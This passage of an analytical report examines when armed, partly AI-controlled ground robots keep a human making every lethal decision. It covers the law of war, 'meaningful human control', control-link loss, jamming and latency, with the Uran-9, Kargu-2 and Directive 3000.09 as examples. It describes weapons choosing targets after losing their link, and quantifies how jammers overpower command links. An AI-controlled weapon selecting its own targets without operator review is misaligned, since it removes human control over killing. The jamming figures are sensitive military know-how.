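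Even a small error rate can lead the robot to shoot more civilians than fighters. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian in 100 for an armed fighter, and 300 civilians and two fighters cross the zone in the hour. On average the robot will shoot three civilians, and at most two fighters. An operator who had to look at each target before the robot fired would at least have a chance to catch the mistakes.

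The assessment is different where there are no civilians. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that the limits on where these weapons are used, and against what targets, are loosening.

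### What the law of war means by an attack

Lawyers usually place the decision before the trigger is pulled. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Under this definition, a robot that shoots back while guarding a gate is carrying out an attack. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, explains that many of the rules protecting civilians depend on whether an operation meets the definition. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

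Attackers must do much of what the protocol demands before anybody fires. Brehm (2019) noted in *Targeting people*, a paper for the British campaign group Article 36, that they must do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are not protected. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A gunner cannot choose a different weapon in the middle of a burst, and cannot easily weigh the military advantage of destroying one position, which depends on plans that may exist only at headquarters.

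Several people can therefore be legally accountable for one attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) explains the Rendulic rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge each person who plans, authorises or carries out an attack by the information reasonably available to that person at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can often see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, but a pilot overhead cannot, so the law expects less of the pilot. A robot's operator is somewhere between the two, with a closer view than the pilot but less ability to hear and look around than the infantryman.

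*So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, an article on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, concludes that the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle and that the open question is where. Other lawyers doubt that the law requires a human assessment at all. They read the rules on precautions as requiring an analysis without specifying who must carry it out, so software could one day do it as well as a person.

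Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe two answers. Roorda holds that people keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures properly, even if no operator takes part in the attack. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists that an operator make a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. The officers of 2013 were much closer to Asaro's view. But if "attack" can mean the whole assault on the farmhouse, even Asaro's version allows one decision to cover people the operator has never seen. To match what Powers said about killing people, the requirement has to apply to each person or to a group the operator has looked at.

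### When a decision is a person's own

To make the decision, the operator also needs some knowledge of the target, enough time to judge, the authority to choose, and the power to refuse or call off the shot.

Ramos's experience shows how difficult it is to meet the knowledge condition. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

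Ramos never touched a trigger, and what he believed was false, but the decision was still his. The knowledge condition is therefore better understood as access to evidence that the person can examine and question than as being right about the target. Otherwise, nobody would have decided on a mistaken killing, and nobody would have to answer for it. Ramos could ask a sniper what he had seen, whereas an operator who gets only a confidence score of 94 per cent has very little to question.

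An operator needs enough time to decide, because a person can press a button without judging anything. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, described somebody "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The time needed depends on the scene, and an operator who has watched a street all morning needs less than one who has just sat down.

An operator can have enough time and a good picture of the situation but still lack the authority to decide. A private under standing orders to approve every target the software marks is passing on the decision of whoever wrote the orders, and that person has not seen the targets.

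The last condition is that the controls must let the operator refuse a shot and must treat no response as a refusal. A robot that fires in ten seconds unless somebody objects has a person on the loop, and a distracted operator will kill people by doing nothing. The operator can call off a bullet only before it leaves the barrel, but may have several more seconds to divert a missile with a working link.

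### Tracking and tracing

Many states and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" for roughly what these conditions describe. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) treated the phrase as a placeholder that still needed precise content. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply some by using a theory from the philosophy of free will. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. This excludes actions caused by a phobia, which doesn't respond to reasons, or by brainwashing, which isn't the person's own process. They treated a weapon and its users as one such process and derived two conditions for meaningful human control.

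One requirement, which the philosophers call *tracking*, is that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. To test this, one asks what the system would do if the facts were different. If there were children at the target, would it detect them and change its behaviour? If there were none, would it avoid reporting any? A good record on past cases does not answer these questions. The philosophers cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies correctly, but researchers found that it did so by looking for snow in the background. Similarly, if most of the fighters in a robot's training pictures were standing beside pickup trucks, the robot might do well in tests and then shoot a farmer unloading his truck.

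The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for the results. Suppose the programmers know that the software confuses brooms with rifles but assume that commanders will allow for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but do not know about the flaw. Both groups have acted fairly sensibly, but the condition is not met because no single person understands both things.

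These conditions do not match the loop terms. A person in the loop who presses a button by reflex may lack meaningful control, and a weapon that chooses its own targets could in theory be under meaningful human control. The philosophers accept Roorda's point that control does not require a person to be near the attack in time and space. But they doubt that present procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, and the chance that an enemy could tamper with it, among other things. They also concluded that the robots of 2018 could not track reasons well enough to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings, though newer AI could change that conclusion.

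An attack can also be wrong even when it is under meaningful control. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions for such control, and is guilty because of it.

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is closer to this than the difference in wording suggests. Directive 3000.09 requires the military departments to make sure that operators and commanders understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, which is about half of the tracing condition. The two standards differ more on tracking. The philosophers want a system that is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, whereas the directive leaves officials to decide how much judgment people must be able to exercise. But the philosophers do not say how much responsiveness is enough, or whose reasons count when a designer and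 a commander disagree, so officials would have to decide those points too.

The robot that guards the bridge overnight might meet both standards if its software reliably spared tractors and crews who surrender, but the human-in-the-loop requirement still forbids it. Requiring a person to make every lethal decision therefore demands more than meaningful human control, at least on this account.

### Hard cases

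MAARS is the easy case because the operator fires it by joystick and makes every choice. The weak point is that a narrow or blurred picture can leave the operator guessing.

In another design, the operator taps a person on the screen, and the gun then aims itself, waits for a clear line of fire and shoots. The operator still chooses the target, but if that person walks behind a wall and the software starts tracking a different person who comes out the other side, it has picked a new target without anyone's permission. The requirement can allow such a gun if it drops the selection whenever it loses sight of the target and the operator must then select again. The selection also needs a short time limit, because a man who was aiming a rifle when the operator tapped him may be carrying a wounded friend two minutes later. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no such limit.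 *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports that machines can reliably recognise raised hands and discarded weapons, so a robot could also cancel the shot when it detects either.

Whether a homing missile selects its own target depends on how the operator uses it. The directive counts a "fire and forget" missile, which finds its own way after launch, as semi-autonomous if tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it can see when it switches on. A missile fired at a lone tank that the operator has seen on an open road attacks the target the operator chose, but one fired into a valley to find whatever tank may be there selects the target itself. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) places even loitering munitions, which circle and wait for the right moment, outside the autonomous category as long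 as a person has designated the target. This can meet the requirement for a human decision if the wait is short, but after half an hour the operator ought to look again, because a school bus may have pulled up beside the tank.

Whether a sentry gun meets the requirement can depend on the mode it runs in. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the Pentagon's definitions because many existing weapons fit several of them depending on their mode, such as C-RAM, a system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. A sentry gun meets the requirement if it detects somebody at the fence and calls a guard, who looks and decides whether to shoot, but not if the guard has pre-authorised the zone and the gun shoots whoever enters. Having the guard supervise the gun in that second mode is not enough, because the Pentagon directive's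 definition of a supervised weapon lets operators step in before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", and somebody could die before the guard stops the gun. Shooting down a mortar shell is not a lethal decision, because there is nobody inside it.

The land mine fails outright, because nobody chooses the person it kills.

### Where the comparison with land mines holds

In *Army and Marines*, Hixson insisted on a man in the loop, then cited land mines as a warning: "I think that is why we got away from land mines." This somewhat overstates the change, since the United States has never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines, so the comparison has no direct bearing on American policy.

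The comparison between a mine and a pre-authorised zone holds where it matters most for the requirement. The soldier who lays a mine and the commander who pre-authorises a zone both set the terms for killing in advance, and a stranger's arrival then sets off the weapon. The Claymore, an American mine that throws steel balls in one direction, can be used with or without a human decision. A person decides to kill when a soldier sets it off by hand while watching the people in front of it, but nobody makes that decision when the mine is rigged to a tripwire.

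In other respects an autonomous robot would differ from a mine, mostly for the better. A camera with good software can often tell a soldier from a child, which a pressure plate cannot do. A robot can also shut itself down at a set hour and record what it did. Its owners can call it back while the link works, so Hixson's complaint about control applies only partly to a robot with a supervisor. But a robot can search for people, whereas a mine stays where somebody put it, and villagers who learn where the minefield is can walk around it.

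Engineers could build a robot that avoided most of the harms mines are notorious for, such as maiming farmers decades after a war, but it would still choose whom to shoot from a description. Hixson's insistence on a man in the loop suggests that he objected to mines not only because nobody can call them back, since a reliable off switch ought to solve that problem.

### What an AI-controlled robot may do

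Under the requirement, AI may drive the robot, plan its patrol and search for people. It may point out someone who seems to be carrying a weapon, explain why, and keep the gun trained on that person while the operator looks. Once the operator has decided to shoot, it may aim and fire within a short time, and it may cancel the shot if the person surrenders or a bystander walks into the line of fire. It may also refuse to shoot whenever its software detects a reason not to.

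The robot may not choose a person to kill, even if it is more accurate than the operator. It may not fire at everyone who fits a description, apply an earlier permission to a new target, or treat the operator's silence as consent. These limits also apply to targeting a tank or truck with people in it, because destroying the vehicle kills the crew. An operator may approve several targets at once only after looking at each of them.

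Soldiers will care most about how the requirement applies to return fire. A robot with a gunfire locator, such as the one on MAARS, could work out where a shot came from and turn its gun that way before the operator understood what had happened. The requirement allows this, but the robot must then wait for the operator to look and give the order to fire. Without that order, it must hold its fire, even while someone is shooting at it.

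## What happens when the control signal does not reach the robot

A robot that fires only on its operator's order depends on the control link, which carries video from the robot and commands to it. Most ground robots use radio. When distance, terrain, jamming or a fault breaks the link, the operator can no longer see through the robot's cameras or tell it to shoot or stop. Engineers call this link loss. It affects ground robots at distances where aircraft easily stay connected. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* explains that hills and buildings disrupt the control signals of ground vehicles, a problem that high-flying drones avoid.

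### Why low antennas lose the signal

Suppose an operator holds an antenna 2 metres above a field, and a barn 5 metres high stands 50 metres away. A drone is flying behind the barn, a kilometre from the operator and 100 metres up. The straight line from the operator to the drone is almost 7 metres high at the barn, so the signal passes over the roof. The line to a ground robot at the same distance never rises above 2 metres and runs into the wall. Radio waves bend a little around edges and pass through some walls, but they lose power each time. Leaves and branches also absorb and scatter them, especially when wet.

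A low antenna receives a weaker signal even on a flat, empty field. The signal reaches the robot by two paths, one direct and one reflected off the ground. The reflected wave hits the ground at a shallow angle, which inverts it, so the two waves nearly cancel if they have travelled almost the same distance. With antennas 1 and 2 metres high and a kilometre apart, the reflected path is only 4 millimetres longer than the direct one, a small fraction of the 125-millimetre wavelength at 2.4 gigahertz, a common frequency for such radios. As the robot moves farther away, the difference shrinks and the waves cancel more completely.

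Engineers estimate the result with the two-ray formula:

Pᵣ = Pₜ × Gₜ × Gᵣ × hₜ² × hᵣ² / d⁴

Pₜ is the transmitted power and Pᵣ is the received power. Gₜ and Gᵣ are the gains of the two antennas, which measure how well they concentrate power in the right direction. hₜ and hᵣ are the antennas' heights, and d is the distance between them. Ordinary spreading of the wave reduces the received power with the square of the distance. The cancellation adds another factor of distance squared, so the received power falls with the fourth power of the distance. For the antennas in this example, the formula is a good approximation beyond about 200 metres.

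When the robot drives from 1 kilometre away to 2, the received power falls to a sixteenth, because it is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the distance. Raising the operator's antenna from 2 metres to 4 quadruples the received power, which is proportional to the square of the antenna's height. To double the robot's range, the operator needs either a transmitter 16 times as powerful or a mast that raises the antenna from 2 metres to 8. The mast is usually easier, but the enemy can see it.

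For the drone flying at 100 metres, this steady cancellation begins only when it is more than 6 kilometres away. Until then, the power it receives falls, on average, only with the square of the distance. With the same transmitter, the drone receives roughly 25 times as much power as the ground robot at 1 kilometre and roughly 100 times as much at 2 kilometres. These figures understate the ground robot's disadvantage because the formula assumes flat ground with nothing in the way.

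### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia learned how much buildings can shorten a robot's control range when it tested the Uran-9 in Syria. The Uran-9, a tracked robot with a 30 mm gun and launchers for four anti-tank missiles, went to Syria in May 2017, according to Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018). Andrei Anisimov, a senior research officer at a Russian defence ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* places the conference at the Kuznetsov Naval Academy and reports that his findings included many critical faults.

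Anisimov's presentation is the best available evidence, since a ministry researcher had little reason to exaggerate a Russian weapon's failures. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, summarised his figures. Operators could control the robot at only 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

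The Uran-9's advertised control range was several times longer, at 2,800 metres according to Task & Purpose, an American military news site, or 2.9 kilometres according to Army Recognition. The robot kept between 11 and 18 per cent of the lower figure. If buildings cut the range of MAARS by the same proportion, it would fall from one kilometre to between 110 and 180 metres.

Some reports give a control range in Syria other than 300 to 500 metres. The National Interest gives a similar range of 300 to 400 metres. Army Recognition gives 33 to 54 metres around high-rise buildings, which is almost certainly a mistake. Somebody may have converted 300 and 500 metres to yards (328 and 547) and lost a digit.

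The two-ray formula gives a rough estimate of how much signal the buildings blocked. If the radio could just reach a robot 2,800 metres away on open ground, then at 400 metres, a seventh of the distance, it would deliver about 2,400 times the power the robot needed. Low buildings blocked enough of the signal to eliminate that excess. This estimate assumes that the radio, rather than another part of the system, set the advertised range.

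Calculating a failure rate from the 19 breaks would require knowing how many hours the robot operated. The two long breaks probably mattered most, since they could have lasted three hours in total, while the 17 short ones add up to 17 minutes at most. A crew can wait out a one-minute break, but after an hour somebody may have to walk into the street and fetch the robot. The National Interest judged that the short range also endangered the crew, because a control vehicle so close behind the robot would probably come under enemy fire.

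### How a jammer breaks the link

A jammer transmits noise on the link's frequency. It succeeds when the noise at the receiver is strong enough relative to the real signal to make that signal unreadable. For commands, the receiver is on the robot, and an armed robot is often closer to the enemy than to its operator.

Suppose the operator is 1,000 metres behind the robot and a jammer is 500 metres in front of it, with identical transmitters and antennas at the same height. The jammer's noise reaches the robot 16 times as strong as the operator's commands, according to the two-ray formula. If the enemy raises the jammer's antenna to four times the height of the operator's, the noise is 256 times as strong. The operator can resist with a radio that hops rapidly between frequencies, which forces the jammer to spread its power, or with an antenna on the robot that favours signals from behind.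 These measures restore some range, but a strong enough jammer can still overcome them.

The robot sends video in the opposite direction, to a receiver beside the operator. In the same example, the jammer is 1,500 metres from that receiver, so its noise arrives at only a fifth of the strength of the robot's signal. The jammer can therefore block the operator's commands without blocking the video. A robot that fires only on command will then not fire, but one that selects its own targets under supervision could kill someone while the operator watches, unable to stop it.

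The opposite failure occurs when a teleoperated robot's video freezes but commands still get through. This is dangerous because an operator who hasn't noticed may fire into a street that has changed in the ten seconds since the last picture. A designer can prevent this by having each firing command carry the time of the last picture the operator received, so that the robot can reject any command based on an old picture.

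### Other ways to carry the signal

An operator who cannot reach the robot directly can send the signal by another route. The figures below are typical, but real equipment varies a good deal.

| Link | Range | Vulnerability to jamming | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relay drone | 10 km or more, if it has a clear view of both ends | High, because noise from distant jammers also reaches it easily | A few to tens of milliseconds |
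| Mesh radios | A few hundred metres to 2 km per hop on the ground | Moderate, since messages can go around one jammed radio | A few to tens of milliseconds per hop |
| Mobile network | Anywhere with coverage | High near the jammer, and the network can also lose its masts or power | Usually tens of milliseconds, more when busy |
| Low-orbit satellites | Almost anywhere under open sky | Lower from the ground, because the antenna points upwards | Tens of milliseconds |
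| Geostationary satellite | Almost anywhere under open sky | Similar, though a jammer can also attack the satellite's own receiver | About 250 milliseconds each way |
| Optical fibre | The length of the spool, up to tens of kilometres | None, but anything that cuts the fibre ends the link | Less than a millisecond |

A relay drone replaces one poor path along the ground with two good ones through the air. But a small battery-powered drone can stay up for well under an hour, and the robot loses its link when the drone comes down. Powering the drone through a cable from the ground keeps it up much longer but ties it to one spot.

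In a mesh network, every radio passes on messages for the others. Soldiers and vehicles can carry the radios, and a robot can drop small repeaters behind it as it enters a building. Each extra hop takes up transmission time, so a long chain on one frequency may not have the capacity for clear video. The operator could then have a link good enough to send a firing command but too poor to show who is in a doorway.

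Mobile networks and satellites offer the longest reach, but they usually depend on a telephone company, satellite operator or government that can switch off the service. Satellite terminals also need a view of the sky, so they do not work in cellars and are unreliable under trees. Geostationary links have a long delay because the satellite is almost 36,000 kilometres up. Sending video to the operator and a command back to the robot takes about half a second in signal travel time alone.

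Optical fibre avoids the problems of using radio near the ground. A signal travels through 10 kilometres of fibre in about a twentieth of a millisecond, and radio jammers don't affect it. But the robot has to trail a thin glass thread behind it, which a passing vehicle can snap, a shell can cut, or the robot itself can run over when turning around.

A robot with two different links, such as fibre and radio, is much harder to cut off than a robot with one, but it still needs instructions for when both fail.

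### What the robot can do by itself

The robot's software has to detect that the signal is lost before it can respond. A common method is a heartbeat, a short signal that the control unit sends many times a second even when the operator is giving no commands. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, the software treats the link as lost.

How long the software waits after losing the signal matters for a machine gun. The M240B on MAARS fires about 11 rounds a second at its full rate. If the link breaks during a burst and the software waits a second before stopping the gun, the gun fires about 11 rounds with nobody in control. A limit of a quarter of a second cuts that to about three. If the limit is too short, the robot halts at every brief loss of signal, but the designer can set separate limits so that the gun stops almost at once and the tracks stop a little later.

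The robot's simplest response is to stop completely. This meets the human-in-the-loop requirement because the robot uses no force, but it may leave an armed vehicle blocking a road or let the enemy walk up and take the gun.

If the robot holds fire and waits when it loses the control signal, its cameras and microphone keep running and it can keep its gun trained on somebody. This meets the requirement that a human make every lethal decision, as long as any earlier choice of target is cancelled and, once the signal returns, the operator looks again before firing.

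A robot can also **return** by itself, with its gun locked. It often doesn't need to go far. If a wall has blocked the signal, backing up a few metres the way it came may restore contact. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well, so the robot may have to navigate by camera and by counting the turns of its tracks. It could drive into somebody on the way, which is a serious safety risk but not a decision to kill.

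A robot that finishes an approved engagement after losing its link is harder to judge. If an operator chooses a man and orders the shot, and the link fails before the gun fires, the operator has made the lethal decision but can no longer take it back. Some flying weapons already work this way. According to Tan, early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, though operators normally flew them until the final dive. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final targets at Russian airfields on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal.

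Firing an already approved shot after the link breaks can meet the requirement if the robot has tracked the target without interruption and the delay is short, as with the gun that aims itself after a tap on the screen. A ground robot needs this exception less than a munition that is already diving, because it can hold its fire. The safer design cancels any shot that has not begun when the link breaks.

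The exception does not apply when the weapon has to identify the target itself. Tan imagined a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Tan thought that searching for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that the Pentagon's definition does not settle whether the swarm may do so. The human-in-the-loop requirement forbids the search, because software would decide which tanks belonged to the formation and nobody would have looked at them in their new positions.

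Finally, a robot can **choose new targets** when it loses contact, which breaks the requirement. This ability is one of the main military attractions of autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a way to operate where the enemy has degraded or blocked communications. The best-known possible case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya. Tan recounts that a 2021 United Nations report described its use against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs its strikes. The missing data link does not prove that the drone chose its own targets, because a drone can lose its link after an operator has picked the target.

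### When the link comes back

An enemy who cannot jam a link for long may still benefit from jamming it intermittently. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, gives an example in an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. A munition with permission to attack within set limits loses its data link and satellite navigation, and correctly does not attack. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading improves, the enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. Short pulses can also take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

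Oktenli proposes removing permission immediately and restoring it slowly. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one to avoid switching back and forth. Designers would specify what must be true before the weapon may navigate, track or attack, and how long those conditions must last after a failure before permission returns. Permission would expire if the sensor picture, the target track or the software version changed before the shot. Testers would attack the link with pulses and check whether permission came back too early.

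The slow recovery is a sound safeguard for any armed robot, but it does not by itself keep a person in the loop. Oktenli would allow permission to return through lasting good evidence, independent confirmation, fresh operator input, or a mixture of these. Only the operator input meets the requirement that a human make every lethal decision. He would also let the weapon still attack some classes of target during a break in the signal if several of its sensors agreed, which is pre-authorisation with better checks.

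Commands need an expiry time because a relay or mesh radio may store a message while the link is down and deliver it afterwards. If an order to fire arrives 40 seconds late, the robot should discard it, because the human who gave it was judging a scene that has since changed.

### The directive's rule on lost communications

When Powers and Hixson spoke in August 2013, the Pentagon already had a written rule for a robot that had lost contact. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required designers to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle or aircraft "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

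The rule prevented a weak or lost control signal from turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. It did not require the robot to stop or return, and it allowed the robot to finish an attack on a target the operator had already chosen, with no time limit. That target could be a whole group, such as Tan's tank formation. For a lone gunman in a window, though, the rule came close to what the two men wanted, because a robot that had lost contact with its operator could not select him as a target by itself.

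Even then, the next paragraph of the 2012 text let three senior officials approve a weapon that did not meet the rule.

The sentence does not appear in the 2023 version. In its place, the Department of Defense exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the military does not intend it to work as an autonomous weapon in any mode. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, explained that the new wording makes clear that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs a review. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, but his note on the paragraph does not mention the deleted sentence.

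The change makes little practical difference for a robot built to choose human targets when its link fails. That behaviour is an autonomous mode, so the robot still needs senior approval. The change matters more for a robot that does this by accident. The 2012 sentence was a specific design rule that engineers could test by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did. The new exemption depends on what the military intends, so a fault would not affect whether the robot qualifies.

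More general rules now have to cover the loss of the control signal. The 2023 glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, so the general duty to limit unintended attacks covers them. Another rule says that a weapon that cannot stay within its limits of time and area must break off or consult an operator, and with the link down it can only break off. This rule does not require a weapon to stop while it is still within those limits.

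The definition of an operator-supervised weapon adds some protection by requiring that operators be able to step in and end an attack even when the weapon system fails. The directive counts degraded communications as a failure. Together, these provisions suggest that a weapon whose supervisor has only a radio link should stop shooting when that link breaks. The directive does not explicitly require this, and an official could argue that a weapon designed to allow intervention still meets the definition when jamming prevents it.

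Another 2023 change makes supervised weapons more dependent on their links. As Scharre pointed out, the old exemption for defensive weapons required them to be in the same place as people, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The new text also exempts them from senior review when they defend an installation from elsewhere over a network or protect uncrewed vehicles. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, but that includes aircraft and vehicles that may have people inside.

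Human Rights Watch noticed a related deletion. The 2012 text required weapons to be robust against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 text dropped those words, which concerned an enemy taking over a weapon rather than cutting off its control signal. A Pentagon official said the department removed "control" for technical accuracy and because the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. The deletion probably matters less than the lost-communications sentence, since the new text still requires safeguards against interference by unauthorised parties.

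No published 2026 revision restores or replaces the old sentence. The White House memorandum that ordered an update in June does not mention lost communications. It requires AI systems to be both controllable and "robust", meaning that they keep performing outside their intended conditions. A robot that kept choosing targets after losing its link might be robust, but nobody could control it while the link was down. The memorandum does not state which requirement takes priority.

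## What happens when the operator's command arrives too late

Even when the control link works, the operator sees each event a fraction of a second late, and the gun fires a fraction of a second after the order. Engineers call this delay latency. The longer it is, the older the operator's view of the target is when the gun fires, and the earlier the operator must cancel a shot to stop it.

### A delay budget for one shot

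The delay has two parts. The first is the time video takes to get from the camera lens to the operator's display, which engineers call "glass-to-glass" latency. The second is the time the operator's command takes to reach the robot and move something on it.

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the video delay and the command delay on a parked car in Luxembourg, steered remotely from a nearby building. They timed the video with a light in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen, and timed the command with gyroscopes on the operator's and the car's steering wheels. The median total delay over a commercial 5G network was 498 milliseconds. The video took 190 milliseconds and the command 311.

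Most of the command's share of the delay, about 270 milliseconds, came from the machinery that turned the car's steering wheel. A gun that is already on target only has to release its bolt. The M240B fires from an open bolt, so the bolt must run forward before the round goes off. At 650 rounds a minute, a full cycle takes 92 milliseconds, and the forward run takes roughly half of that. With a little extra for an electric trigger, the total is about 70 milliseconds.

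The operator is the slowest part of the system. A person waiting for a light to come on can press a button in about a quarter of a second. An operator needs longer to notice that a man on a screen has raised his hands and then release the trigger. Half a second is optimistic, even if the operator is already watching him closely.

| Stage | Delay in milliseconds | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera captures the scene | 120 | Provost and colleagues, by subtraction |
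| Software prepares and compresses the video | 39 | Provost and colleagues |
| Network carries the video | 15 | Provost and colleagues |
| Software decodes the video | 11 | Provost and colleagues |
| Screen shows the picture | 8 | Provost and colleagues |
| Operator notices and reacts | 500 | Assumption |
| Software reads and processes the command at both ends | 25 | Provost and colleagues |
| Network carries the command | 10 | Provost and colleagues |
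| Trigger and bolt move | 70 | Estimate for the M240B |
| Total | About 800 | |

The equipment accounts for 0.3 seconds of this and the operator for the rest. A military radio and camera could be faster or slower than a research car's. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) measured a video delay of 150 to 160 milliseconds in a laboratory test with a similar light and sensor. Sending the video from a moving car would add 2 or 3 milliseconds over short-range roadside radio, or 18 to 20 over 5G.

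At the slow end, *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) reports a mean video delay of 450 milliseconds on a remotely operated android, even though the average network round trip took less than 50 milliseconds. The camera and video software evidently add more delay than the radio. Both cars would meet the 250-millisecond limit that the Army's Picatinny Arsenal set for video from armed robots, but the android would not.

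A manufacturer's figure for video delay may leave out much of it. *TeleMultiStream* (2026), which describes a video system for robot operators, notes that a timer inside the software starts only when the camera delivers a finished frame and stops when the software sends the picture to the display. In the Luxembourg car, such a timer would have missed the camera's 120 milliseconds and the screen's 8, or two-thirds of the video delay. To measure the full delay, a buyer has to put a light in front of the camera and time how long it takes to appear on the screen.

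### How distance changes the budget

Distance adds almost no delay at the ranges where MAARS works. A radio signal covers one kilometre in about 3.3 microseconds, during which a running man moves a hundredth of a millimetre.

By contrast, sending the video and the command through a geostationary satellite adds about 0.48 seconds and raises the total to nearly 1.3 seconds.

Armed drones have long accepted delays like this, but they launch guided missiles, and nobody can correct a machine-gun bullet in flight.

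Weak signals once delayed orders to SWORDS, the robot that went to Iraq in 2007, by as much as eight seconds, according to a Wired report by Noah Shachtman that the blogger jjwiseman (2007) reposted. That is far longer than the delay over any satellite link, and a man running at 3 metres per second covers 24 metres in that time. Before the deployment, engineers changed SWORDS to ignore any command it did not receive right away. They also added a three-part arming procedure and a switch that let soldiers shut the robot down. QinetiQ does not seem to have published a delay for MAARS.

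A robot should ignore an order to fire that arrives late, but it should obey an order to stop whenever it comes, because a stop order that is three seconds late can still save somebody. Robert Testa of Picatinny warned Lopez that too much caution can endanger a soldier who is using the gun to save himself and others, if so many messages are dropped that "the weapon often stops shooting".

### The last moment to call off a shot

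If a satellite link adds half a second of delay, a man running across a street at 3 metres per second moves an extra 1.5 metres, about three times the width of his body, before the operator's order reaches the gun. If the operator aims at the man's position on the screen, the burst passes behind him and hits whatever is there.

A surrender is a worse problem than a miss, because the operator may hit exactly the person he or she aimed at. For every shot there is a last moment at which something in the street can still change the outcome. It comes before the shot by

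T = V + R + C + G

where V is the video delay, R is the operator's reaction time, C is the delay in processing and sending the command, and G is the time the gun takes to respond. Anything that happens later than T before the shot is too late, however attentive the operator is.

A soldier lying behind the same gun has no V or C, but still has R and G. The table uses the figures from the delay budget and assumes that the gun takes as long to stop as to start. The last column applies when a man raises his hands during a burst.

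| Who controls the gun | Last moment before the shot | Rounds fired after his hands go up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soldier behind the gun | 0.57 seconds | 6 |
| Robot's operator, by radio | 0.8 seconds | 9 |
| Robot's operator, by geostationary satellite | 1.28 seconds | 14 |

The radio link therefore adds less than a quarter of a second compared with a soldier on the spot, so the man faces two or three more bullets. This difference matters, but a tired or frightened soldier could easily be that much slower than a rested operator. The satellite link adds 0.7 seconds and about eight bullets, which is much harder to excuse.

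The bullet's flight time adds a delay for both the soldier and the operator. At 150 metres, the distance used in the Fort Benning trials, an M240B round takes about 0.2 seconds to arrive. At the 800 metres the Army had hoped for, it takes about 1.4 seconds, longer than all the other delays in the radio budget combined. At long range, a person can therefore surrender or walk into the line of fire after the shot is fired, and no improvement to the robot would help.

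At short range, the delay added by radio control can determine who gets hit. For example, a gun might be firing at a target 150 metres away when a woman walks out of a doorway beside the target, 1.2 metres from the line of fire. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, she reaches the line in 0.8 seconds. If a soldier behind the gun sees her at once and stops firing, the last bullet passes after about 0.76 seconds, just before she reaches the line. If an operator controls the gun by radio, the bullets keep coming for almost a full second, and the last two could hit her.

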